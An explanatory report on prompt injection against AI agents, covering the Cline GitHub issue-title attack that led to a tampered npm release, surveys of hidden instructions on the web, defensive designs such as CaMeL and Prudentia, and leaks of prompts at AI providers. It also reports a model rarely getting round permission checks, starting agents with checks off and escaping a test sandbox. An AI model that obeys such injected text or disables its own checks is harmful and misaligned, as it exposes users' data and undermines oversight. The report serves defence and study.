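The attack on the AI coding tool Cline had real victims. Programmers install Cline as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up an AI helper, running on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue in Cline's GitHub repository. An issue is a public bug report or question, and anyone with a GitHub account can open one. The system copied the issue's title directly into the model's instructions, and the helper could run commands on its temporary machine.

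The helper held almost nothing worth stealing except a key to Cline's Anthropic account. It could read the code, which was already public, and reply to issues. But its machine shared a cache of reusable files with the automated job that published a test version of Cline every night, and that job had the tokens for publishing Cline's software.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December and describes the full attack in *Clinejection* (2026). Instructions in an issue's title could get the helper to install a package containing an attacker's code. That code could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then put tampered files in their place. The nightly job would load the tampered files and expose its tokens, which the attacker could use to publish full releases as well as test versions. Khan tried the first step on his own copy of the repository,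 and the model followed the instructions every time.

He reported this to Cline on 1 January and sent three more messages over the next five weeks without getting a useful answer. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the helper within 30 minutes. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its staff then began replacing the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public store from which programmers download JavaScript packages. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one.

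On 10 February someone wrote anonymously to Khan, claiming to have Cline credentials that still worked, including one for npm. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked everything. But one token still worked, and on 17 February someone used it to publish a tampered version of the command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, without asking the user.

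The tampered version was available for about eight hours. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, sells tools that detect such attacks, but the figure is plausible. According to a report included in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, programmers download Cline about 90,000 times a week, or roughly 4,300 times in eight hours. Probably fewer people were affected, since automated systems also download packages.

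Cline says that OpenClaw is harmless and that nobody gained access to user data. Likhith considers it dangerous to install secretly because it runs permanently in the background and can read files and run commands. He also cites a serious flaw in older versions. That flaw probably didn't matter here, because the script installed the latest version, in which OpenClaw's developers had already fixed it. But the attacker could just as easily have installed a program that steals passwords. The nightly job also held tokens for Cline's editor extension, which had five million installations, and those tokens worked until 9 February.

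The evidence linking the flaw to the tampered package is good but incomplete. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched an archive of public GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. Its title contained instructions for the AI helper, in wording copied from tests Khan had run in a public copy of the repository. Whoever opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February the nightly job failed in an unusual way, which Khan recognised as a sign that someone had tampered with the cache.

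It is therefore well established that someone tried the attack, the cache showed signs of tampering soon afterwards, and someone later misused a token exposed by this flaw. It is an inference that the helper obeyed this particular title and that the same person published the package. Khan says it was "presumably" the same person, and according to the AI Incident Database, an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the flaw. Cline explains how the attack could work but doesn't mention the issue of 28 January. Bargury thinks the attacker was probably someone who looks for flaws to collect rewards, because the same account had just tested a different weakness in a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such people. This would also explain why the payload was harmless.

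The hostile issue appeared 27 days after Khan's first report. Cline later removed the helper in half an hour, and if it had done so within those 27 days, this attack would have failed. Cline admitted in its post-mortem that giving the helper command access was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which means letting them run commands on its machine.

### Measuring hidden instructions on the web

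A single case can't show how often attackers use prompt injection. In April 2026, Google reported on a search for hidden instructions across the public web, using Common Crawl, an archive that takes a monthly snapshot of 2 to 3 billion pages. Google first searched for known phrases, such as commands for a model to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of the suspicious text and assess whether it was out of place on the page. Finally, people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection.

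Some of the genuine instructions were pranks, such as one that told assistants to tweet like a bird. Others asked AI systems to add useful context to a summary, recommend the site's owner over competitors or stay away. One site tried to lure AI systems to a page that never finished loading. Google found only a few attempts at data theft, all crude. Some asked the AI to collect internet addresses and passwords and email them to the attacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low*. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

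Google reported that the number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it did not give the counts, so the rise could have been from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. Three months is also a weak basis for a forecast, though the number would triple in a year if that pace continued (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0).

The method probably misses the most skilled attackers. A search for familiar phrases would not have caught the EchoLeak email, which was written to look like normal business correspondence. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and any page behind a login. Google acknowledges both limits and says it will study social media separately.

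In the same week, the security company Forcepoint published *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes examples from live websites. Its author, Sewani, found them by searching for similar phrases. One told AI agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to delete files, and a third to hand over a secret key. Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique, and that similar wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation".

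His examples support a milder conclusion. One asks for a poem about corn, and another tells the AI to repeat the word "cows". The page that asks for a secret key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking competition. It may therefore have been part of an exercise. People also copy jokes and test phrases from one another, which would explain the similar wording without an organised group. Sewani doesn't identify anyone who lost money or data. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the two studies, notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

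*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a better example of criminal intent. In December 2025 the team found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advertisement that a compliance team had already approved it. The page was a real scam, so its owner had an obvious motive for the trick. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which the trick fooled an advertising checker in actual use.

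Unit 42 counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording such instructions and says that attackers are "actively" using them. It rates severity by the action requested, because defenders seldom see whether an attack succeeds, so a command to delete all files counts as critical even if no agent would obey it. Google found similar commands but thought they were unlikely to succeed. The three companies found similar instructions on the web and disagree mainly about how alarming they are. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against these attacks, and Google, which makes AI models that could be targets, has reason to sound calmer.

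Academic researchers have also begun to measure the problem. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, revised in November) examines how common such instructions are on web pages, how people write them and for what purpose. Like the companies' studies, it covers the web and not private email.

### Rare or unseen

The numbers may be low because attackers are not yet using injection to steal data on a large scale. Google favours this explanation, arguing that attackers weigh effort against reward and that injection used to be difficult and unreliable. Thieves also had easier methods, such as stealing a vendor's tokens. The person who attacked Cline had a working method but used it to install a harmless program.

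It is also possible that the attacks that matter arrive by private email, where no web search can find them. A hidden instruction on a website is useful to a thief only if an AI system with access to something valuable happens to read the page. An email goes straight to a chosen employee whose assistant can read the mailbox, so a serious thief would probably choose email. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a test from August 2026 in which Gibney's team at Forcepoint used ordinary web formatting to hide instructions in an email, then sent it through an AI summariser. The attack met the criteria for success that the team had set in advance every time. However, the summariser had no safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against a commercial product.

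Victims might also never discover such a theft, or might blame a stolen password if they later found their documents for sale. In EchoLeak and Rovo, the user saw nothing alarming, and in EchoLeak the data left through a Microsoft service that the company's monitoring tools would normally trust.

If criminals were using injection as widely as they have used stolen tokens, investigators would probably have traced some thefts back to an email by now, because hundreds of thefts are hard to keep secret. The published causes of the large thefts of 2025 and 2026, such as Drift and Binance, were stolen tokens and infected computers. Widespread theft by injected email is therefore unlikely so far, but a few careful attacks on chosen companies could easily have gone unnoticed. The web studies offer little reassurance to a company whose assistant reads outside email, because they didn't cover email,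 where it is most exposed.

The current numbers are also a poor guide to the next few years. David C points out that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Prompt injection got its name only in 2022, and companies are still connecting models to their data. Google expects the number and quality of attacks to grow, because AI systems have become more valuable targets and attackers can use AI agents to do much of the work.

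Better evidence would have to come from the companies that handle email. Microsoft already runs a classifier that screens what Copilot reads for hostile instructions. Regular counts of what it blocks, with a sample checked by people, would show more about the danger to companies than another search of the public web.

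## Designing an AI system so that hidden instructions can do little harm

Developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions hidden in an email or web page, but they can make such attacks fail more often and do less damage when they succeed. They can train the model to resist the instructions, filter what it reads and writes, and restrict what the system can do. A skilled attacker may find wording that gets past the training and filters, so ordinary software should enforce the restrictions regardless of what the attacker writes.

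| Defence | How it works | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer trains the model on many attacks until it keeps to the user's request | Little for the customer, but only the model's developer can do it | An attacker finds wording that still works |
| Filters | A separate program removes hostile text, links or images | It also blocks some harmless content | Hostile text that resembles ordinary business gets through |
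| Restrictions | Ordinary software refuses actions outside fixed limits | The system can do fewer tasks, and someone has to set the limits | An action within the limits can still do harm |

### Training and filters

Google DeepMind (2025) trained its Gemini models to ignore hidden instructions and answer the user's original request. An automated system wrote the instructions used in training, which tried to extract sensitive information during realistic tasks. Google reports no significant loss of performance on normal tasks. In one email test, a program repeatedly rewrote its attacks and kept the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that the program's success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5, which had received the training.

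Google therefore put other defences around the model. Classifiers look for hostile instructions in what Gemini reads. Other software removes suspicious links from its answers and cleans up formatting that could load an outside image. Gemini also asks users to confirm some actions.

A filter on an assistant's answers can block an attack without recognising it. If the filter blocks all images from unknown sites, the wording of the attacker's request makes no difference. But the filter has to recognise every way of writing a link, and in EchoLeak Microsoft's filter missed one.

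Some of these safeguards work much better than others. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an attacker with 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no added safeguards, 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards, and 1.4% with its improved ones.

Filters also flag harmless text by mistake. Suppose a company's assistants read 10,000 outside emails a day, of which five are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag about 105 emails a day, about 100 of them harmless. If staff have to check them all, they will soon expect every warning to be false. If the assistant skips flagged emails, some customers will get no reply.

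### Test results from 2026

AI developers publish test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed, because an attacker who fails can reword the attack and try again. Anthropic has published the most detail. VentureBeat reports the results for Claude Opus 4.6, and the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reports those for Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5. The most recent figure for OpenAI is in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

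| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Controlling a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Controlling a computer through its screen | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
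| Claude Opus 5, July | 129 browser scenarios | Not given | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | Instructions in outside content | Not given | 2.87% |

The same model can be very safe in one product and easy to attack in another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but when the model controlled a screen, an attacker with 200 attempts usually succeeded. A buyer should ask for test results that match the intended use.

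Results from different system cards are also hard to compare. The June card gives Opus 4.8 a rate of 2.09% in coding, although the older Opus 4.6 scored 0% in February. The test had probably become harder. Newer models have done better when compared on the same test. Opus 4.8 failed 5.5% of the time on Gray Swan's test, and Opus 5 failed 2.0%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of indirect injection.

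OpenAI's models resist malicious instructions less well when they arrive in outside content than when they are typed into the chat. GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks, but its failure rate was almost 300 times higher for indirect ones. The indirect rate is the one that matters for an assistant that reads a mailbox. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also found that an earlier model resisted indirect attacks less well than direct ones.

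There is less public information about Gemini. VentureBeat noted that the card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute success rates. The security company PromptArmor says that its benchmark *FrontierBreach*, a set of attacks built around business tasks, is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in showing that its tests are the hardest. If it is right, Gemini 4 Carbon resisted the attacks in every other benchmark but failed against some of the new ones in *FrontierBreach*.

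Published tests can miss this kind of failure. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers who adapted to twelve recent defences could get past them (described in Dongol, 2026, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*). Two months later, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Opus 5 passed all 129 scenarios in its test, which is impressive, but a model that failed in 2.3% of such scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). An attacker may also write an attack unlike any in the test.

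A company should choose a model with good results, because these attacks now fail far more often than they did in 2025. It should still design the system assuming that an attack will succeed. At GPT-6 Sol's rate, about 29 of every 1,000 attacks like those in the test would succeed, and one may be enough to empty a mailbox.

### Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits the damage when a model follows a hidden instruction. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" proposal, in which one model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted content, while a second model reads that content but has no tools. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that CaMeL adds labels recording where each piece of data came from, so that the system can refuse to send the data somewhere unsuitable.

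Suppose the account manager asks an agent, "Send Priya the file we agreed on in Tuesday's meeting notes." A client attended the meeting and can edit the notes.

1. The planning model receives the manager's sentence and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets the name of the file from them, fetches the file, looks up Priya's address in the company directory and emails her the file.
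2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them untrusted because an outsider can edit them.
3. The reading model receives the notes and a question about which file to send. It returns a file name. The interpreter stores the name under the same untrusted label, and the planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter fetches the file, along with the list of people who may open it, and gets Priya's address from the directory.
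5. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the company's policy. One sensible policy allows the agent to send a file only to people who may already open it. If Priya is on the list, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter refuses or asks the manager.

Now suppose the client has hidden a line in the notes asking for the full customer list to be sent to an outside address. The reading model might follow that instruction, but it can only return text, and the program has no step that sends anything to that address. The client might get the reading model to return the name of the customer list instead of the name of the agreed file. Priya would then receive the customer list if she is allowed to open it, and nothing otherwise. The client would not receive the list in either case.

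The result would be less certain if the manager had asked the agent to send the file "to whoever the notes mention", because the client could then supply their own address through the notes. The policy would still block the email, since the client isn't allowed to open the customer list.

Labels also have to follow data when the agent combines it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains this with sets of readers. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may receive a summary of both.

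### The costs of this design

Someone has to label every data source and write a policy for every tool. The labels rely on existing permissions, so if a forgotten shared folder is open to the whole company, the interpreter will let the agent send its contents to any employee. A company therefore has to correct its permissions before the policy in the example protects very much.

The agent also can't do some tasks. A planner that can't read an email can't carry out a request such as "do everything on the list Anna sent me", because the steps are in the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* calls the fixed split between two models "a rigid design choice". It also warns that designers often relax the guarantees to keep such systems usable, so a reviewer should look closely at the exceptions.

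The design controls where data goes and which actions the agent takes, but the agent's summaries can still contain false information. If the manager asks what the client agreed to, the reading model can still report a false 30% discount that it read in a hidden sentence. The label marks the answer as untrusted but doesn't correct it, so a person who makes decisions from the summaries still has to check them.

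Researchers have used AgentDojo to measure how many fewer tasks agents complete under these designs. The benchmark covers office work in banking, Slack, travel and a general workspace, with attacks hidden in emails, files and web pages. Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, report that the designs reduced the completion rate by up to 30%. They think the comparison is unfair to the secure designs because earlier studies tested those designs with no human help, but let the unprotected agent take every action as if a person had approved it.

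### CaMeL's successors

Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how often each agent would need approval. They compared four designs, including FIDES, which is an earlier Microsoft system, and Prudentia, their own successor to it. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL because its planner may open untrusted content when it has to. After that, FIDES treats everything the planner does as untrusted and restricts its actions. Prudentia also gives the planner the policies, so that it can look for a way to do the task without breaking them.

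The results with OpenAI's o3-mini model, averaged over five runs, were:

| Design | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and policies only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). No attack succeeded, partly because the researchers assumed that the labels were correct and that a person would reject any harmful action. Both models are now old, and a more capable planner might find permitted ways to complete tasks more often.

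Prudentia also blocked every attack in WASP, which tests agents on imitation GitLab and Reddit websites, and it needed no approvals there. Attackers diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to read what strangers had written. Answering customers' emails is a much harder task because it depends on what the emails say.

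An agent that remembers earlier requests might save a summary of a hostile web page on Monday and read it on Thursday as if it were the company's own note. *SPA* (2026) describes a design in which saved results keep their labels from one request to the next, and the planner still can't read their contents. The agent also has to produce its complete plan before any tool runs. The researchers extended AgentDojo to cover such delayed attacks.

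The results for FIDES, Prudentia and *SPA* come from benchmarks. A company that wants this protection in a product should ask the vendor whether the model that chooses actions also reads outside text, and what software checks each action. A vendor that answers that it trained the model to ignore hidden instructions is describing a different defence.

### When to take tools away

A simpler design lets one model do everything but removes its dangerous tools when it starts to read untrusted content. Dongol used computer-checked proofs to work out when this makes an agent secure. His test compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and limits but never follows hidden instructions. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary one.

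This allows for intended disclosures. Dongol's example is a user who has told her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by hiding an instruction to send the calendar, because he could have asked for it openly, but he does gain by hiding an instruction to include a password reset code, because the assistant would never have sent that in reply to a genuine request.

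Dongol proved that an agent passes this test if it loses every tool a hidden instruction could use before any untrusted content can influence it, and never gets those tools back. If the agent reads an email, opens a private file and then gives up its ability to send, an instruction in the email can make it send the file first. Giving up the tool after reading the email but before opening the file is safer, but the agent can still leak anything private it already had in memory. Meta's Rule of Two, which allows an agent to browse first and lose its ability to communicate externally later, is therefore safe against leaks only if the agent starts with nothing private.

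The proofs cover leaks but not other harm, such as deleted files. They also apply only to agents that set their plan before reading untrusted content, and many agents choose each step as they go. Dongol also points out that a system that refuses every action would pass his test, so developers have to check separately that the agent can still do its job. For example, an agent without a sending tool can summarise an email but can't answer it.

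### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six ways to build a useful agent with restricted powers. The researchers, some of whom also worked on CaMeL, think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to be reliably safe with current models, and recommend building agents for particular jobs.

- Action selector: the model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might show a link to the last order or open the password settings.
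- Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted content. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to the boss, text in the calendar can't add another recipient, but it can change what the email says.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a very limited answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A hostile document can get itself counted as an invoice but can't affect how the others are treated.
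- Dual LLM: one model plans, and another without tools reads the untrusted content.
- Code-then-execute: the planning model writes a program for the whole task, as in CaMeL.
- Context minimisation: the system removes text that the model no longer needs. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search and then delete the message, so that a demand for a huge discount can't influence the quote.

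The patterns that restrict the agent most are the easiest to trust. An action selector is immune to instructions in retrieved data because the model never sees that data, but this also means it can't summarise an email. A plan-then-execute agent can do much more but is less protected. If it has planned only to find and move files, hidden instructions could still make it move sensitive ones to a public drive. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore advise combining patterns.

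The protection each pattern gives also depends on how much the reading model can return. If it can return only "yes", "no" or a number, it can't pass on a hidden instruction as it could in a paragraph. A developer can often replace the paragraph with a form that has fixed choices, which works well for invoices but badly for complaints.

### Limiting where data can go

The most useful control that companies can apply without redesigning the agent is a short list of places where it may send data, with everything else blocked. The list should leave out any site that forwards requests to other addresses, since the EchoLeak attack got data out through a Microsoft service that did this. It should also leave out sites where an attacker can have an account. For example, a coding agent that may post anywhere on GitHub can post a company's secrets in a stranger's public project.

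A list of approved recipients is better than a list of approved companies. An email to a colleague can't send data directly to an outsider, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker can use it to ask the colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. The colleague would have little reason to doubt an email from the user's own account.

The assistant's app shouldn't load images or open links automatically, because the web address can contain stolen data. Users lose very little when automatic images are turned off in a tool that mostly produces text. Links are more useful, so the app can keep them but show the full address and wait for a click. A long address full of random characters may make a careful user suspicious, but many people will click anyway, so showing only links to approved sites is safer for sensitive data.

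Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting or changing records, but doesn't by itself stop a leak. Some tools that seem read-only can also do more than read. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of "find", a standard command for locating files that can also run a program on each file it locates. They recommend giving the agent a search tool that can't run programs.

The model also has to be unable to change the limits placed on it. In its September system card, Anthropic reports rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with the checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, with no attacker involved. But an agent that can turn off a check to finish a task could also do so because of a hidden instruction.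 A firewall outside the agent's machine is much harder for the agent to change than a setting on that machine.

### Asking a person to approve

Many products ask for the user's approval before taking consequential actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, can read files without approval but needs it to use other tools, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Requiring approval protects against mistakes as well as attacks, and it works with almost any agent.

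The weakness of asking people to approve an AI system's actions is that they approve out of habit. Someone who has clicked "allow" 40 times that morning without a problem will probably click it again. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful person can miss an attack, because an email draft can contain stolen data in characters that don't appear on the screen. Software can remove those characters before the user sees the draft.

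A user's approval should also apply to one exact action, including the recipient, the text and any attachments, and the agent should need a new approval if any of these change. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the system records only that the agent may send one message. A hidden instruction makes the agent use that permission to send private data first, and the system then blocks the reply the user wanted.

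Users are more likely to pay attention to each approval request if they get fewer of them. Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for a piece of content rather than approve each action that follows from it. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user approves once instead of ten times, but a hidden eleventh task would also go ahead without another request. This method suits a short plain-text message from a known colleague much better than a long web page.

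A company can also require approval only for actions that are hard to undo or that send data outside the company, and use fixed limits for the rest. The approval request should show where the data came from and where it is going. Ordinary software has to produce that information, because a model that has followed a hidden instruction may describe the action misleadingly.

### Choosing controls for three common systems

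A mailbox summariser has to read private mail and text from strangers, so the company should leave it no way to send anything out. The summariser should have read-only access to the mail and no tool for opening web addresses, and the app that displays its summaries should not load images and should show links only to approved sites. A hostile email could still put a false statement into a summary, so the app should list the emails the model received, and users should open the original before they act on anything important.

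If the summariser only produces a morning digest, the developer can have a separate copy of the model summarise each email and combine the summaries with ordinary software. The copy that reads a hostile email then has no access to other messages that it could be tricked into leaking. Because each copy sees only one email, it can't connect an offer in one with the answer in another, so this design won't work for questions such as "where are we with this client?" If users also want replies, the assistant can draft them for the user to send from the ordinary mail program.

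A customer-service agent takes text from users who are strangers. An action selector suits most of its work, because customers tend to ask for the same few things, such as a return, a delivery date or a change of booking. Ordinary software should confirm who the customer is and restrict the whole session to that customer's records. Even a very short list of actions would not have protected Meta's support assistant if the list included "link a new email address".

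When the agent needs to answer a question in its own words, it can search the company's help pages, but the search should exclude product reviews and other text written by outsiders. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a filter that rejects off-topic questions, though a user can get past it by combining a permitted question with a forbidden one. The filter may save the company some embarrassment, but protecting customer data requires the restriction on records. Requests that fit none of the actions should go to a person, which will cost more and take longer.

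A coding agent is the hardest of these to restrict, because it has to read outside documentation, run commands and change files. Requiring approval for every command would remove most of the benefit, and programmers would soon stop reading the requests. The company should instead run the agent in an isolated environment that contains the project but no passwords or keys for live systems. Its network access should be limited to the company's code repository and an approved source of software packages. With these limits, the agent will sometimes be unable to get documentation or a package it needs, and someone will have to add it.

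Isolation can also fail. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, according to Anthropic, which rated the incident low in severity. For very sensitive projects, a separate model without tools can turn outside documentation into a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, so that the coding agent never reads the original text. But the agent then loses the explanations and examples, which programmers often need most.

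Code that an agent writes can carry an attack out of the isolated environment. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent could add a reference to a malicious package, which the programmer would then download later. A person should therefore review the finished change before merging it into the main project, and software should flag any new package or web address in it. One careful review of a complete change is easier to keep up than dozens of approvals along the way. The system that publishes the software should not share files or credentials with the agent, so that an attacker can't repeat the attack on Cline.

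## Protecting prompts, chat histories and files stored by AI services

AI services keep copies of what their users send, often in several places and sometimes at companies the users have never heard of. An attacker who reaches one of these copies can read the prompts, answers and files without tricking the model or stealing a customer's access token. Customers can reduce this risk by sending less text, passing it through fewer companies and choosing services that keep it for less time.

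### Where the text of a request ends up

When an account manager asks an assistant to summarise a client's emails, copies of the question and the emails may afterwards exist in:

- the app's chat history, which lets the manager reopen the conversation later;
- the systems of a reseller or router, which forwards requests to the companies that run the models;
- the model provider's servers, which hold the request while the model works on it and may keep it longer to look for abuse or to train new models;
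- logs that engineers use to find faults, and samples of real requests that they use for testing;
- the assistant's memory, where it saves facts from one conversation for use in later ones.

Many assistants also have a search index, a searchable copy of the company's documents. Deleting the chat may remove only the copy in the chat history.

Users often don't know which companies hold the other copies. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a break-in at Fireworks AI, a supplier to Notion's AI, exposed some Notion AI users' chats. Those users had no reason to think about Fireworks AI. Users can also create copies themselves by sharing chats. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details* reports that in July 2026 at least 200 conversations people had shared from Claude appeared in Google's search results.

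### The Dragos experiment

From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos tested whether outsiders were reading the prompts that customers send to AI services. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports that his team put canary tokens, which are fake secrets or links whose use reveals an intrusion, in two million prompts. The team found three breached providers, stolen prompts, and services that ignored customers' privacy settings.

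KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how Dragos put unique links and credentials in each prompt, including working keys to empty AWS accounts. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who tried it must have got it from that prompt, and Dragos could look up the model, router and privacy setting used for that prompt. The requests also contained the address of an image on a Dragos server, which recorded every system that fetched the image. Dragos sent slightly faulty requests, which made each router return the error message from the next company in the chain. It traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it couldn't identify.

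The most serious leaks came from companies that run models. Attackers had broken into at least three of them, the first by mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every bait prompt that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and with them about 200 AWS keys. They tried some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add their own users (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). The providers were handling other customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

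In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were marked Zero Data Retention (ZDR), meaning the provider should not routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

Dragos also found leaks at an online marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request. Some sellers offered low prices, switched on logging and read what customers sent. One person on a home connection in France took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to a server with them. Customers could reach these sellers without choosing to, because one router was secretly forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

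The last group of leaks involved a Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name. Its systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection". This also happened when the prompts went through American companies that resell the lab's models.

An opened link is weaker evidence of theft than a used password or key, because a security scanner may open links to check for malware, and a model with a search tool may open one to answer the question. But no legitimate service has a reason to log in with a customer's AWS key and create new users. The experiment also can't show what share of all prompts leak, because Dragos chose which services to test and how many prompts to send to each.

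### What the providers have admitted

OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many providers, acted three days after Dragos published its findings. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) states that the company removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each being one provider's access point for a particular model. Some endpoints lost that status only as a precaution, and OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

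Three providers have confirmed incidents publicly. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, gives the causes and dates:

| Provider | Cause | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a token for a private store of prompt samples | Requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
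| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax, a Chinese AI company | Some requests to MiniMax models, no dates given |

Together was probably one of Dragos's three cases. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the stolen samples included five fake credentials planted by security researchers, and the dates fit the earliest breach. Together had collected the samples for software testing and kept them in a private repository. Companies can easily forget such testing copies when they list what they store, but the copies are as useful to thieves as the originals.

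The cause of the largest breach is less certain. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos thinks the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If that is right, no retention setting could have protected the keys. Dragos inferred the copying from the pattern of thefts, and no provider has confirmed it.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarises a notice of 24 November in which MiniMax offers an explanation for some of the opened links. MiniMax says a security monitoring system extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and opened some automatically. It says it has turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached outsiders.

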